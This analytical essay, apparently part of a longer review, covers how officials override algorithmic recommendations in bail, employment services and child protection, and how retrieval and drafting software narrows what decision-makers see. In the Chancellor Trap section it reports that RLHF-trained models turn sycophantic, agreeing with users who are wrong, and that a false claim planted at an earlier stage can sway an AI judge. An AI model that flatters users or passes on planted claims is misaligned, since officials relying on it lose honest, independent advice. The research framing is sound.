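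The other results concern the algorithm's design. One is that an algorithm should not simply recommend what it would do if it decided alone. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with a case in which the judge and the algorithm each hold half of the relevant facts. With the costs above, an algorithm deciding alone would detain everyone whose risk it put above 25%. If it instead advises a judge who has no reluctance to depart from its recommendations, it should recommend detention only above 50%. If the judge is reluctant to override a detention recommendation, the cut-off should be higher still. More generally, if officials follow one recommendation too readily, the designer should make the algorithm give it less often, although McLaughlin and Spiess prove this only when officials' reluctance to depart from the recommendation is small and some technical conditions hold.

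The designer can also add a neutral answer, such as "don't know", to the system's two recommendations. If officials are not reluctant to depart from the neutral answer, there is a rule for when to give each of the three answers that leads to decisions at least as good as those of the human alone or the algorithm alone. Where officials treat a risk score as a recommendation, the system can withhold middling scores. This removes information and would leave an official with no reluctance to depart from recommendations worse off, but it can improve the decisions of one who defers too much, because she can contribute most in borderline cases.

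These proposals assume that the designer and the official agree about the harms and differ only over the burden of overriding the system. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that if the designer and the official also disagree about the harms, a burdensome override may improve decisions by the designer's standard. An agency that wanted to stop clerks from favouring certain applicants might deliberately make overriding burdensome. But an agency that only wanted high compliance could do the same by requiring a longer form, without changing the official's formal right to override.

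In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) describe an official by what she would decide without a recommendation and whether she would comply with one. A recommendation can change the outcome only if it differs from what she would have decided and she follows it. A designer therefore needs evidence about how people respond to recommendations as well as an accurate prediction.

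### A limited number of overrides

The bail model treats each override separately. In practice, using one now may leave fewer for later, because housing places are limited or a manager will tolerate only so many exceptions. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model an official who has $K$ overrides to use over $T$ periods.

In each period, two households arrive and only one can have a scarce resource, such as a place in transitional housing. The default gives it to the needier household. The official can override this and give it to the other, which raises total welfare if the other household would benefit more. The default is right with probability $p$. When it is wrong, overriding it raises total welfare by $\Delta$, which varies from case to case. (In the bail model, the same symbol stands for a cost.) "Wrong" here means only that total welfare would be higher if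 the other household got the resource, and someone who thinks that the neediest should always come first would not call that an error.

Let $V(\tau,k)$ be the most welfare the official can expect with $\tau$ periods and $k$ overrides left, and let $\mu$ be the average welfare from following the default for one period. Then

$$V(\tau,k)=\mu+p\,V(\tau-1,k)+(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{V(\tau-1,k),\ \Delta+V(\tau-1,k-1)\}\big],$$

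where the average is over cases in which the default is wrong. If the default is right, the official keeps all her overrides. If it is wrong, she either lets the error pass and keeps them all, or takes the gain and goes on with one fewer. She should therefore override only when the gain is at least

$$V(\tau-1,k)-V(\tau-1,k-1),$$

which is what the override would be worth if she saved it.

Suppose an official can override the system only once in two periods. In each period the default is wrong half the time, and overriding a wrong default gains 8 on average. In the last period she has no reason to save the override, so she uses it on any error. Saving the override for that period is therefore worth $0.5\times 8=4$ on average, so in the first period she should let an error pass if correcting it would gain less than 4.

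She will therefore sign some recommendations she knows are wrong, even though she is attentive and faces no penalty for departing from them. An auditor who saw only her approvals might conclude that she agreed with the software or hadn't read the file. If the gains follow an exponential distribution, where larger gains are progressively rarer, she lets about 39% of first-period errors pass. With three periods and still only one override, the first threshold rises to about 6.4 and she lets about 55% pass.

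Even with this limit, she can gain a good deal from one override when there are only two decisions. In the two-period exponential case, a single well-timed override gains about 6.4 on average, compared with 8 if she could correct every error. Using it on the first error she saw would gain 6, so patience adds little. Over hundreds of decisions, one override could correct only a tiny share of the errors, however well she chose.

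Pokharel and colleagues assume that the benefit to each household can be written as $a+sX$, where $X$ has a fixed distribution, $a$ shifts all the benefits up or down and $s$ scales them. Their main theorem is that neither $a$ nor $s$ affects the probability that an optimal official uses an override, however many periods and overrides remain. The shift cancels because a gain is the difference between two households' benefits. Multiplying the benefits by ten makes each gain ten times larger, but the value of waiting also becomes ten times larger. In the example, the average gain becomes 80 and the threshold 40, so the gain from correcting an error exceeds the threshold just as often as before. With exponentially distributed benefits, the official leaves her override unused in the first of the two periods about 70% of the time at any scale.

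When a caseworker should use a limited number of overrides depends on how the sizes of errors are distributed. If most errors are minor but a few are disastrous, she should save her overrides for the disasters. If errors are all of similar size, she should use them earlier and more routinely, because waiting is unlikely to bring a much better use for them. In a simulation with 20 periods and 5 overrides, most overrides came towards the end under a heavy-tailed distribution, which produces occasional huge gains, but were spread almost evenly under a thin-tailed one. Pokharel and colleagues conclude that software should help caseworkers judge when to use an override, as well as flag which cases deserve one.

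The theorem requires gains to be independent from one period to the next and to all scale together. It would probably fail if the official also faced McLaughlin and Spiess's flat burden of departing from a recommendation, such as an hour of paperwork, because that burden stays the same when the stakes rise. Higher stakes would then lead to more overrides.

Pokharel and colleagues compare the model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter, the usual option, or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. Caseworkers had no scoring tool to recommend placements in those years, so the researchers inferred a baseline by fitting short decision trees to the placements, using 34 facts about each household. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction,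 which happened in 21.3% of cases.

Overrides varied with the places available. When more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers were less likely to send a household to a shelter if the baseline pointed to transitional housing. A one-standard-deviation rise in departures (4.4 exits) was associated with 19% lower odds of such a downgrade. Downgrades were more common when more shelter beds had come free. This fits the model, in which caseworkers give up less by overriding when there is an extra place, but it also fits almost any account in which scarcity affects decisions.

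The timing of overrides also has several possible explanations. The odds of an override were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. They were also higher in October, when the US federal financial year begins, than in November, December or June. The model would produce this early use of overrides if gains were thin-tailed, meaning that very large gains were rare. But fewer staff work at weekends, and households that have waited until Monday may be in worse shape than usual and fit the baseline less well. That would raise the Monday rate even if nobody was rationing overrides.

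Pokharel and colleagues treat the data as descriptive. They can't observe what any override gained, so they can't check whether caseworkers let small errors pass and saved their discretion for large ones. The records also lack an independent account of the routine, so some "overrides" may just be mistakes by the decision tree. The measured override rate falls from 23.4% to 19.7% as the tree becomes more detailed, though the main associations held when the researchers varied its depth. Even so, the data show experienced staff departing from their own habits, which may be quite different from overruling software.

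### What the models leave out

All three models treat what the official knows about her own judgement as fixed. In practice, an official who overrides a recommendation and later sees the result could learn whether she was right to trust herself, which might make an early override worth more than its immediate gain. She may also learn nothing, for example when a defendant is detained and nobody can observe how he would have behaved if released. Pokharel and colleagues say they leave out learning, softer limits on overrides, and cases where the official can only roughly estimate the gain from overriding.

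Repetition can make a refusal more valuable. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) points out that voters who face one final offer have no reason to reject it in order to influence later ones. Romer and Rosenthal's original voter is in that position, though they went on to consider a series of elections in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979). *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) gives an example in which accepting a bad proposal brings a loss of 0.35 each time and each round counts for 60% as much as the one before. Accepting it for ever brings a total loss of $0.35/(1-0.6)=0.875$, while vetoing it brings none. In another of the paper's examples, each veto removes an expensive proposal from the later menu, so more of the remaining proposals pass. The paper's proposals come from a fixed procedure rather than a strategic proposer, so it is a fairly good match for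 software. But a rejected plan will come back next month unless somebody turns the director's refusal into a new constraint.

A caseworker's reputation could make later overrides easier or harder. If her overrides usually turn out well, her manager may stop questioning them, which would lower her cost of departure and increase her informal budget. One conspicuous mistake could have the opposite effect. In the models, the cost and the budget don't depend on her record.

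Officials can also act together. Romer and Rosenthal note that voters who want lower spending have a strong incentive to form a coalition against the setter, though organising one may take considerable resources. If enough residents could commit to voting "no" until the superintendent proposed £5 million, the £1 million fallback would be a much weaker threat. Judges who all depart from the same kind of recommendation are harder to single out than a judge who does so alone, and their departures give the agency a reason to re-examine the algorithm.

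## How often officials override deployed systems, and with what result

Officials sometimes sign recommendations they distrust. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that gave each unemployed person a profile, based on a scored questionnaire, to guide what help they got. Staff could change the profile. Using interviews, documents and statistics, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it.

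They conclude that this reluctance depended on circumstances, and they examine factors including an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, how managers interpreted the policy, and working conditions. They also found that staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. These staff were using discretion, perhaps a good deal of it, but the statistics show no override. The number of accepted profiles in Poland is therefore a poor guide to how often staff agreed with the algorithm or worked around it.

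### What counts as an override

Other officials have been less hesitant. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studied 130,705 decisions that 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service made in 2022. An algorithm used 26 facts about each jobseeker and their neighbourhood to predict whether they would find work unaided within six months. It then recommended searching alone, job-search assistance from a private company, or more intensive support such as training. Caseworkers saw the recommendation but not the score behind it, so they couldn't see from the screen whether a case was borderline.

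How freely caseworkers could override the algorithm depended on the change they wanted to make. They needed a committee's approval to put a jobseeker into job-search assistance against its recommendation. The service strongly advised against taking anyone out of that assistance, and caseworkers who did so had to give a reason. They could make other changes freely.

Caseworkers departed from the algorithm's recommendation on whether a jobseeker should search alone or join a programme 13.5% of the time on average. They departed from 9% of recommendations to search alone and 54% of recommendations to join a programme. The average is low because the algorithm recommended searching alone for about nine jobseekers in ten.

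Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found much the same pattern among 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations for release and 54% of those for detention, or 18% overall. In both countries, officials overrode the software's rarer recommendation more than half the time, even though their overall override rates were low.

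Both rates also include events that no official chose. The Swedish data had no field for the caseworker's actual decision, so Rambjer inferred it from what happened next. If a caseworker agreed with the algorithm's recommendation of training but the course had no places until the fourth month, the data could show an override. In the bail study, a defendant counts as released only if he gets out. If a judge follows a release recommendation but sets bail at $500, and the defendant can't pay, the case counts as an override.

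Override counts may miss some real disagreements. Swedish caseworkers could correct a jobseeker's details and run the algorithm again. If the recommendation then changed to the one the caseworker wanted, the caseworker no longer needed to override it.

### Recommendations and blame

McLaughlin and Spiess assumed in their bail model that departing from a recommendation can itself have a downside for an official. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used a change in Kentucky law to look for this effect in real decisions.

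Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 with a checklist, mostly about their criminal history. Scores up to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. Within a day of a defendant's arrival in jail, a court officer phoned the judge to describe the case, and could mention the risk level. The judge then decided on bail within a few minutes. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The checklist and the judge's authority to decide stayed the same.

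After this change, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got lenient bail (no money required) rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Judges could already learn the risk level before the change, which suggests that the recommendation did more than pass on information.

Part of the increase might have come from the law's other requirement, that officers mention the risk level. This had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases, and adjusts for the rest. After that adjustment, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, those just below the high-risk cut-off. The base rate was around 16%, so this amounts to five or six more defendants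 in every hundred. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could probably have recognised as low risk without an algorithm.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges, because the legislature would share the blame if a defendant released on its advice committed a crime. This is plausible, and Albright cites reports of New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. But the Kentucky records include judges' decisions, not their motives. Judges who changed course out of respect for the legislature, rather than fear of bad press, could have produced the same figures. The difference matters for assessing how much control judges had, because a judge who defers to a statute on principle is acting on her own reasons, while one who defers out of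 fear may not be.

Judges could easily override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk". They refused lenient bail in roughly half the cases where the law recommended it, but the recommendation still changed a large number of decisions. Similarly, the mid-Atlantic judges overrode most detention recommendations, but their release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detain.

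The legislature could have used the same checklist to make bail decisions stricter. Albright calculates that a cut-off score of 4 would have matched how lenient judges already were. The state chose 14, which put 90% of defendants in the group recommended for lenient bail.

A low override rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose that staff at three job centres each override 1% of recommendations. Staff at the first read every file and nearly always agree with the software. Staff at the second disagree with one recommendation in ten but rarely override, because a manager questions everyone who does. Staff at the third have four minutes per file, which is too little time to work out whether they disagree. Protection from blame would raise the override rate at the second centre, and more time might raise it at the third. Neither would change it much at the first, where staff already have all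 the control that the law intended.

### Whether overriding improved decisions

Frequent overrides show that officials are affecting outcomes, but not whether they are improving them. Improvement is hard to measure in bail cases. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 13 of those released miss court or are arrested again. She should be compared with an algorithm that also releases 80, the ones it ranks as safest, rather than one that releases only 60, because she may think that more people should go free. But she detained some of the algorithm's 80, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released.

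Angelova and colleagues used differences between judges to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Cases went to whichever judge was on shift, so assignment was close to random among defendants arrested at the same time and place. Judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released far more of them than others. The researchers took all defendants below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct (a missed court date or a new arrest) among the people that judge released. They extended the line to an imaginary judge who releases everybody to estimate the misconduct rate for the whole group. They repeated this for many scores so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

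By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than if they had picked defendants at random, although that share is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 points. (The journal version by Angelova and colleagues reports the same 90% and 10%.)

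They also estimate that if the court had released everyone, 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested again. Among the people judges chose to release, the figure was 15.9%. The gap is small enough to be chance, but if the judges had been good at detaining the riskiest defendants, the rate among those they released should have been clearly lower than 14.7%.

These results depend on the extended line. If the researchers had instead assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. But when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or the worst about the few defendants beyond that point, at least 87% of judges still did worse.

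A court that wanted to let only its best judges override would have trouble identifying them. The best judges overrode about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, political party and a law degree didn't predict performance either. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The skill seems to be real, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, but the estimates are too noisy for a court to act on for most individual judges.

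Unlike the weaker judges, the better ones used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. They then detained more low-risk people, with no detectable reduction in misconduct.

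Swedish caseworkers did somewhat better against their algorithm, but most still did worse than it. Rambjer adapted the same method, reasoning that if caseworkers are good at spotting who can manage without help, the people they leave to search alone should often find work. Employment in that group after six months was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people, and only 20% of caseworkers outperformed the algorithm. Caseworkers overall still seem to have done better than random assignment, by about half a point. (Rambjer's text says they did worse, but the table and the other figures imply the opposite.) Those who outperformed the algorithm overrode it less often than the rest, so in Sweden, unlike in the bail court, a high override rate was a mild sign of poor decisions.

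The Swedish algorithm classified only 68% of outcomes correctly, against 57% for random guessing, and relied heavily on postcodes because the service had little data about individuals. Before replacing it with an updated version in April 2023, the service weakened it further by using cut-offs that gave people with longer spells of unemployment easier access to programmes. This choice was never recorded as an override, but on Rambjer's measure the cut-offs lowered performance by about one point, nearly as much as the caseworkers' discretion did. Fewer than 5% of caseworkers did better than the original ranking.

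### What else an override might be for

A caseworker who scores badly on this measure may have been pursuing a different goal. The Swedish service wanted both to help the people most likely to stay unemployed and to raise employment overall, and these goals can conflict. Someone with poor prospects might gain nothing from a course that would get a more employable person hired. The algorithm ranked people only by their prospects, so even if its predictions had been perfect, caseworkers could still have added useful judgments about who would benefit from a course.

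Rambjer estimates that going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by 1.4 points. The effect at twelve months was smaller and not statistically significant. Employment should have risen with overrides if caseworkers had been sending people to the programmes that helped them most. Programmes also keep people from taking jobs while they last, and training may take a year or two to help, which is longer than the data could follow most people. Rambjer finds that this delay explains less of the fall than the caseworkers' choice of whom to send.

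In 502 cases, caseworkers took jobseekers out of job-search assistance because they thought them likely to find work, and they were often right. This group's job-finding rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the average jobseeker's would have been without help. In another 195 cases, the reason was that the jobseeker had declined the help, and this group's rate was 32 percentage points below average. Judged by need, these 195 overrides were very poor decisions. But the service's rules told caseworkers to take jobseekers' wishes into account, and some caseworkers may have thought that an adult who doesn't want a job coach shouldn't have to have one.

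Fairness could be another reason to override. Rambjer found that the algorithm recommended programmes to immigrants more often than their job prospects warranted. Caseworkers partly corrected this by giving more places to people born in Sweden, which made access more equal by Rambjer's standard. But employment among the Swedish-born then fell, at least in the short run, while employment among immigrants didn't change.

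This kind of defence is much weaker for the bail judges, because the law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct and so ruled out any other aim. The less accurate judges also did not seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, and these tended to be the more accurate judges.

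The bail judges could override for any reason and often did, which changed whether defendants went free or stayed in jail. They had a good deal of control, at least over outcomes, but most of them made decisions worse by the law's own standard when they used it. So anyone who defends a right to override because it improves decisions has to show that it does in the system concerned. Another defence, from Sparks and Jayaram, is that citizens can blame an official and the official can feel that blame. This defence doesn't depend on the official being accurate, but anyone who relies on it should also say how much extra misconduct, or how many lost jobs, they would accept in exchange.

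### A score without a recommendation

The most encouraging evidence comes from an algorithm that made no recommendations for officials to override. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a child-protection agency in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and they investigated about 30%. The algorithm gave each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the agency would take the child into foster care within two years. The score was based mainly on the family's past record with the agency and didn't take the new allegation into account.

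For 17 months from November 2020, teams could see the score for about half of households, chosen at random. The trial covered 4,681 children. Using the score was voluntary, but teams recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Grimon and Mills then used hospital records from the whole state to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit that doctors associate with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the teams could see. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. The difference in the index is only just statistically significant, and the fall in injury admissions just misses significance. The share of children with the worst outcomes fell by more than half, from 1.5% to about 0.6%, but the researchers hadn't planned that test in advance. They found no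 clear effect on repeat reports about the same children.

When teams could see the score, they did not investigate more families or more children with high scores, but they chose differently in ways the score doesn't capture. The children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. Discussion notes mentioned siblings and custody more often, and included more about whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from piecing together a family's history, which left them more time to consider the latest allegation in light of that history. Consistent with this, the benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

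The results for different groups of children are less certain. Harm seemed to fall most for Black, Hispanic and low-income children and for girls, but the differences between groups could be due to chance. (An earlier draft reported them as highly significant because of what Grimon and Mills found to be a software error.) Without the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children. This gap largely disappeared when teams had the score, but the trial included only 170 Black children, so the true size of the change could be very different.

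An override rate would have wrongly suggested here that the teams were ignoring the score, when it was helping them. Teams investigated about 30% of children at every score. Suppose an auditor had treated the top 30% of scores as recommendations to investigate and the rest as recommendations not to. The auditor would have counted overrides in about 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, or about 42% of all cases.

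This result is compatible with the bail study's because the two studies made different comparisons. Grimon and Mills compared people who had an algorithm with people who didn't, while Angelova and colleagues compared people who had an algorithm with the algorithm alone. The bail judges may well have decided better with their algorithm than without it, but still worse than the algorithm alone.

The Colorado trial couldn't test the algorithm alone, partly because state law requires some investigations whatever the family's history, such as when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse. Grimon and Mills instead estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children outside that group would have been no worse off without a visit. Under realistic assumptions about how much investigations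 help, teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Grimon and Mills's stronger claim, that people and the algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone, is therefore plausible but unproven for child harm. Relying on the score alone would also have meant investigating noticeably more Hispanic and low-income children.

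Several features might explain why discretion worked better in Colorado. The social workers had heard the allegation and knew that the algorithm didn't take it into account, so they had a good idea of what they could add. The bail judges usually made up their minds before the hearing from a written report, which included a recommendation as well as scores. The social workers had to reach a unanimous decision, while each judge decided alone. The trial tested these features together in a single county, so it can't show which mattered.

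## How selecting and drafting information shapes the decision

The Colorado social workers learned about a family's past from a score, but they heard the new allegation themselves. An official has less independent information if software also finds, ranks and summarises the documents and writes the decision. Even if she faces no penalty for disagreeing and no limit on overrides, she may sign a decision she would have refused if she had read the whole file.

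### From the file to the draft

Suppose a housing official must decide whether a tenant has to repay £6,000 of benefit that the council kept paying after she moved. She does not have to repay it if she reported the move and the council ignored her. The file has 140 documents, and the most important is a badly typed note of a phone call in March, in which she said she was "at my sister's now".

The official asks the system for evidence that the tenant reported a change of address. In a common design, a model turns the question and each document into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $q$ is the list for the question and $d$ the list for a document, the software scores the document by

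$$\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. It then keeps the documents with the highest scores, perhaps the top eight. If the phone note comes ninth, it goes no further.

Even if the system retrieves the note, a language model may summarise it as "the tenant disputes the overpayment", and the draft letter may leave it out altogether. If retrieval, summarising and drafting each preserve the decisive fact nine times in ten, independently of each other, it reaches the letter in about 73% of cases. Either way, the official sees a fluent letter that cites the right regulation. She could check every document it cites without discovering the omission.

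A draft also frames the question. Dominguez Braswell (2026), a judge, writes in *Invisible judgments* that every ruling is built from "micro-judgments" about framing, anchoring and assumptions, which badly designed AI can hide. If the housing letter opened with the £6,000 overpayment to the tenant, the official would look for a reason to excuse her, but if it opened with the council's failure to act on a phone call, the official would look for a reason to make her pay.

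### What checking costs

Signing the letter takes seconds, but checking it properly means going back to the 140 documents, which is the work the council bought the software to avoid. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) calls this kind of problem a "verification gap", in which someone keeps the authority to decide but can't practically check what reaches them. Practical control then moves to the people or systems that select the evidence and write the drafts. Niu argues that relying on the draft is a rational response to the work that checking requires, and that personal weakness isn't needed to explain it.

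Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* describes the same imbalance in terms of marginal cost. One more AI-generated decision may cost almost nothing, but if somebody disputes it, a person has to examine that case.

As in Aghion and Tirole's model, the case for checking weakens as the software improves, even in a conscientious agency. Suppose checking a draft takes 40 minutes and catches every error, while correcting an error that gets through takes the agency 20 hours. Checking then saves time only if more than one draft in thirty is wrong. If 5% of drafts are wrong, an agency trying to save staff time should check them all, and no errors get through. If a better system cuts the rate to 2%, the same agency should stop checking. For every 1,000 decisions, it then spends 400 hours on corrections instead of 667 on checking, but sends out 20 wrong decisions. This calculation leaves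 out the harm to the people who receive them, some of whom will never complain.

Niu cites a 2024 study in which leading legal research tools produced false material roughly 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. At that rate, checking their output is clearly worthwhile.

An agency could have another model do the checking, but that model may also be steered. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening stage can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore earlier claims may not be a good fix, because suppressing their influence also removed some helpful corrections.

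### Three Chinese courts

Niu takes the idea of the Chancellor Trap from Chinese imperial history. Emperors had the final say, but they couldn't see conditions across a large territory or read everything that officials sent them. Niu picks three cases in which intermediaries gained control without taking the throne.

At the end of the Qin dynasty, in the third century BC, the chancellor Zhao Gao wanted to revolt and needed to know who would resist him. According to the historian Sima Qian, he presented a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some courtiers kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had those who had said deer prosecuted, and after that the officials were terrified of him. The emperor could still give orders, but his officials risked punishment for advising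 him honestly.

Tang emperors lost control of the order in which information reached them. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, they used palace eunuchs to carry military orders faster than the civil service could. The eunuchs started as messengers and came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine that arrived after he had approved a military campaign could play no part in that decision.

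The Ming case is about drafting. The dynasty's founder abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to hold all executive power himself, which left nobody to process the paperwork. Grand secretaries took over reading incoming documents and attached a slip with a proposed reply to each. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. The official history of the dynasty criticises the emperor for approving whatever the secretaries proposed.

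This last case is the closest to modern drafting software. Anyone who rejected a secretary's slip had to work out another answer and write it down, as the housing official must if she rejects the letter. But the complaint in the Ming history is as hard to interpret as a low override rate, because secretaries who had learned what the emperor wanted would also have had all their drafts approved.

The Tang comparison also works fairly well, since a document that ranks ninth is about as useful to the official as the late famine report was to the emperor. Software has the advantage that an agency can log what the search left out, as Niu proposes, or run it again with different words. But a blind spot in a widely used retrieval model will recur in every office that uses it, whereas the eunuchs filtered the reports of only one court.

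Niu's comparison with the Qin court is weaker. It likens Zhao Gao's punishments to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. Models trained this way tend to agree with users who are wrong, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. In the story, however, the emperor could see that the animal was a deer, and his courtiers contradicted him to please Zhao Gao. A sycophantic model agrees with the person using it, so an official who relies on one hears too little disagreement with her own first impression. Schlegel's *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* argues that in the courts, a tool that confirms its user's assumptions can make an attorney a stronger advocate but a judge a worse decision-maker. The deer story seems to better describe an office where managers punish staff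 who question the software, which can happen with any software.

Niu chose these cases because each isolates a single mechanism, so they can't show how often relying on intermediaries ends badly. Chinese rulers also found partial remedies. Under the Qing, the dynasty after the Ming, selected officials could send sealed reports directly to the emperor, who could compare them with the ordinary paperwork.

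### Fewer recorded failures

Niu suspects that modern administrations absorb their failures internally, which should mean that fewer become public. Niu looked for this pattern in ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024, using incidents from the AI Incident Database, which collects publicly reported failures and controversies. Niu measured digitisation with a United Nations index of how extensive and sophisticated a government's online services are.

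A country was less likely to have any recorded AI incident if it had scored higher on the index the year before. An increase of 0.1 on the index's 0-to-1 scale was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in the chance of an incident. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A second model gives a result in the same direction that is significant at the usual 5% level, but it uses only six countries, because the other four had an incident either every year or never. The UN publishes the index only every two years, so the nine years of data contain at most five scores for each country.

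Niu describes the result as being about state capacity as well as digitisation, which goes further than the main models, where incidents are compared only with the online-services index. Niu used another part of the UN's data, on education and skills, to predict growth in the AI workforce. That link was positive, though again significant only at the 10% level.

Even a precise result would have two explanations. Suppose a country's agencies have 100 AI failures in a year and one in ten becomes public, so the database records 10. The database will record five if digitisation halves the number of failures. It will also record five if there are still 100 failures but agencies settle more complaints quietly, so that only one in twenty becomes public. Niu calls this observational equivalence, meaning that the public record is the same whether an administration prevents failures or hides them.

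Niu found no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per million people, and takes this as a sign that digitisation makes failures quieter but no less serious. This is weak support because the rate also counts recorded incidents, so it depends on publicity in the same way. Niu also describes this estimate as covering only the cases where an incident had been recorded, but it has 80 observations, the same as the full sample.

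Niu's other evidence comes from two scandals. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against welfare recipients automatically, and the Dutch tax authority used a risk algorithm that steered families claiming childcare benefits into harsh fraud enforcement. In both highly digitised states, harm built up for a long time before it became a public issue. The scandals prove that a system with few reported problems can be doing serious harm, but not that this is usual, because a system that works well never gets a public inquiry. Niu accepts that the data can't rule out that high-capacity governments are simply safer. Re-examining a random sample of closed files in each country would be a better test, since it would find failures that nobody had reported.

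### Experiments on reliance

Niu's argument also assumes automation bias, which psychologists have studied for decades, mostly in aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who trace the bias to limited attention and find that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. The paper adds that language models explain their advice fluently, which makes the advice seem more credible.

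In two experiments on government decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to judge a teacher's performance. Participants saw a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with evidence that contradicted it. In the first study, the 605 participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, replicated that result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

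They then ran the experiment on 1,345 civil servants. They again found no sign of automation bias, and this time no selective adherence either. The childcare benefits scandal had broken shortly before, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that it had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment had no group of officials who hadn't heard of the scandal. The comparison between advisers also could not reveal deference to algorithms if people deferred equally to experts.

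Selective adherence is a problem for anyone who relies on human review to correct a biased system. If officials always deferred to the algorithm, an auditor could at least predict their errors from it. If they accept the errors that match their prejudices and correct the rest, the final decisions can be more biased than the algorithm's recommendations. *Bias in the Loop* (Ugale, 2026) describes both tendencies among American fraud examiners, who may rely too much on a risk score or be drawn to familiar patterns of fraud.

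In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a larger experiment with 1,411 professionals outside government, who worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant made twelve decisions, each between two applicants for a job or a loan. Some decided alone, while others had advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

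The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the European Commission, concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination. But the professionals did not follow the advice blindly. Their choices matched it in only about 55% of cases, and choosing between two applicants at random would match it in half. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, partly because the professionals overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred.

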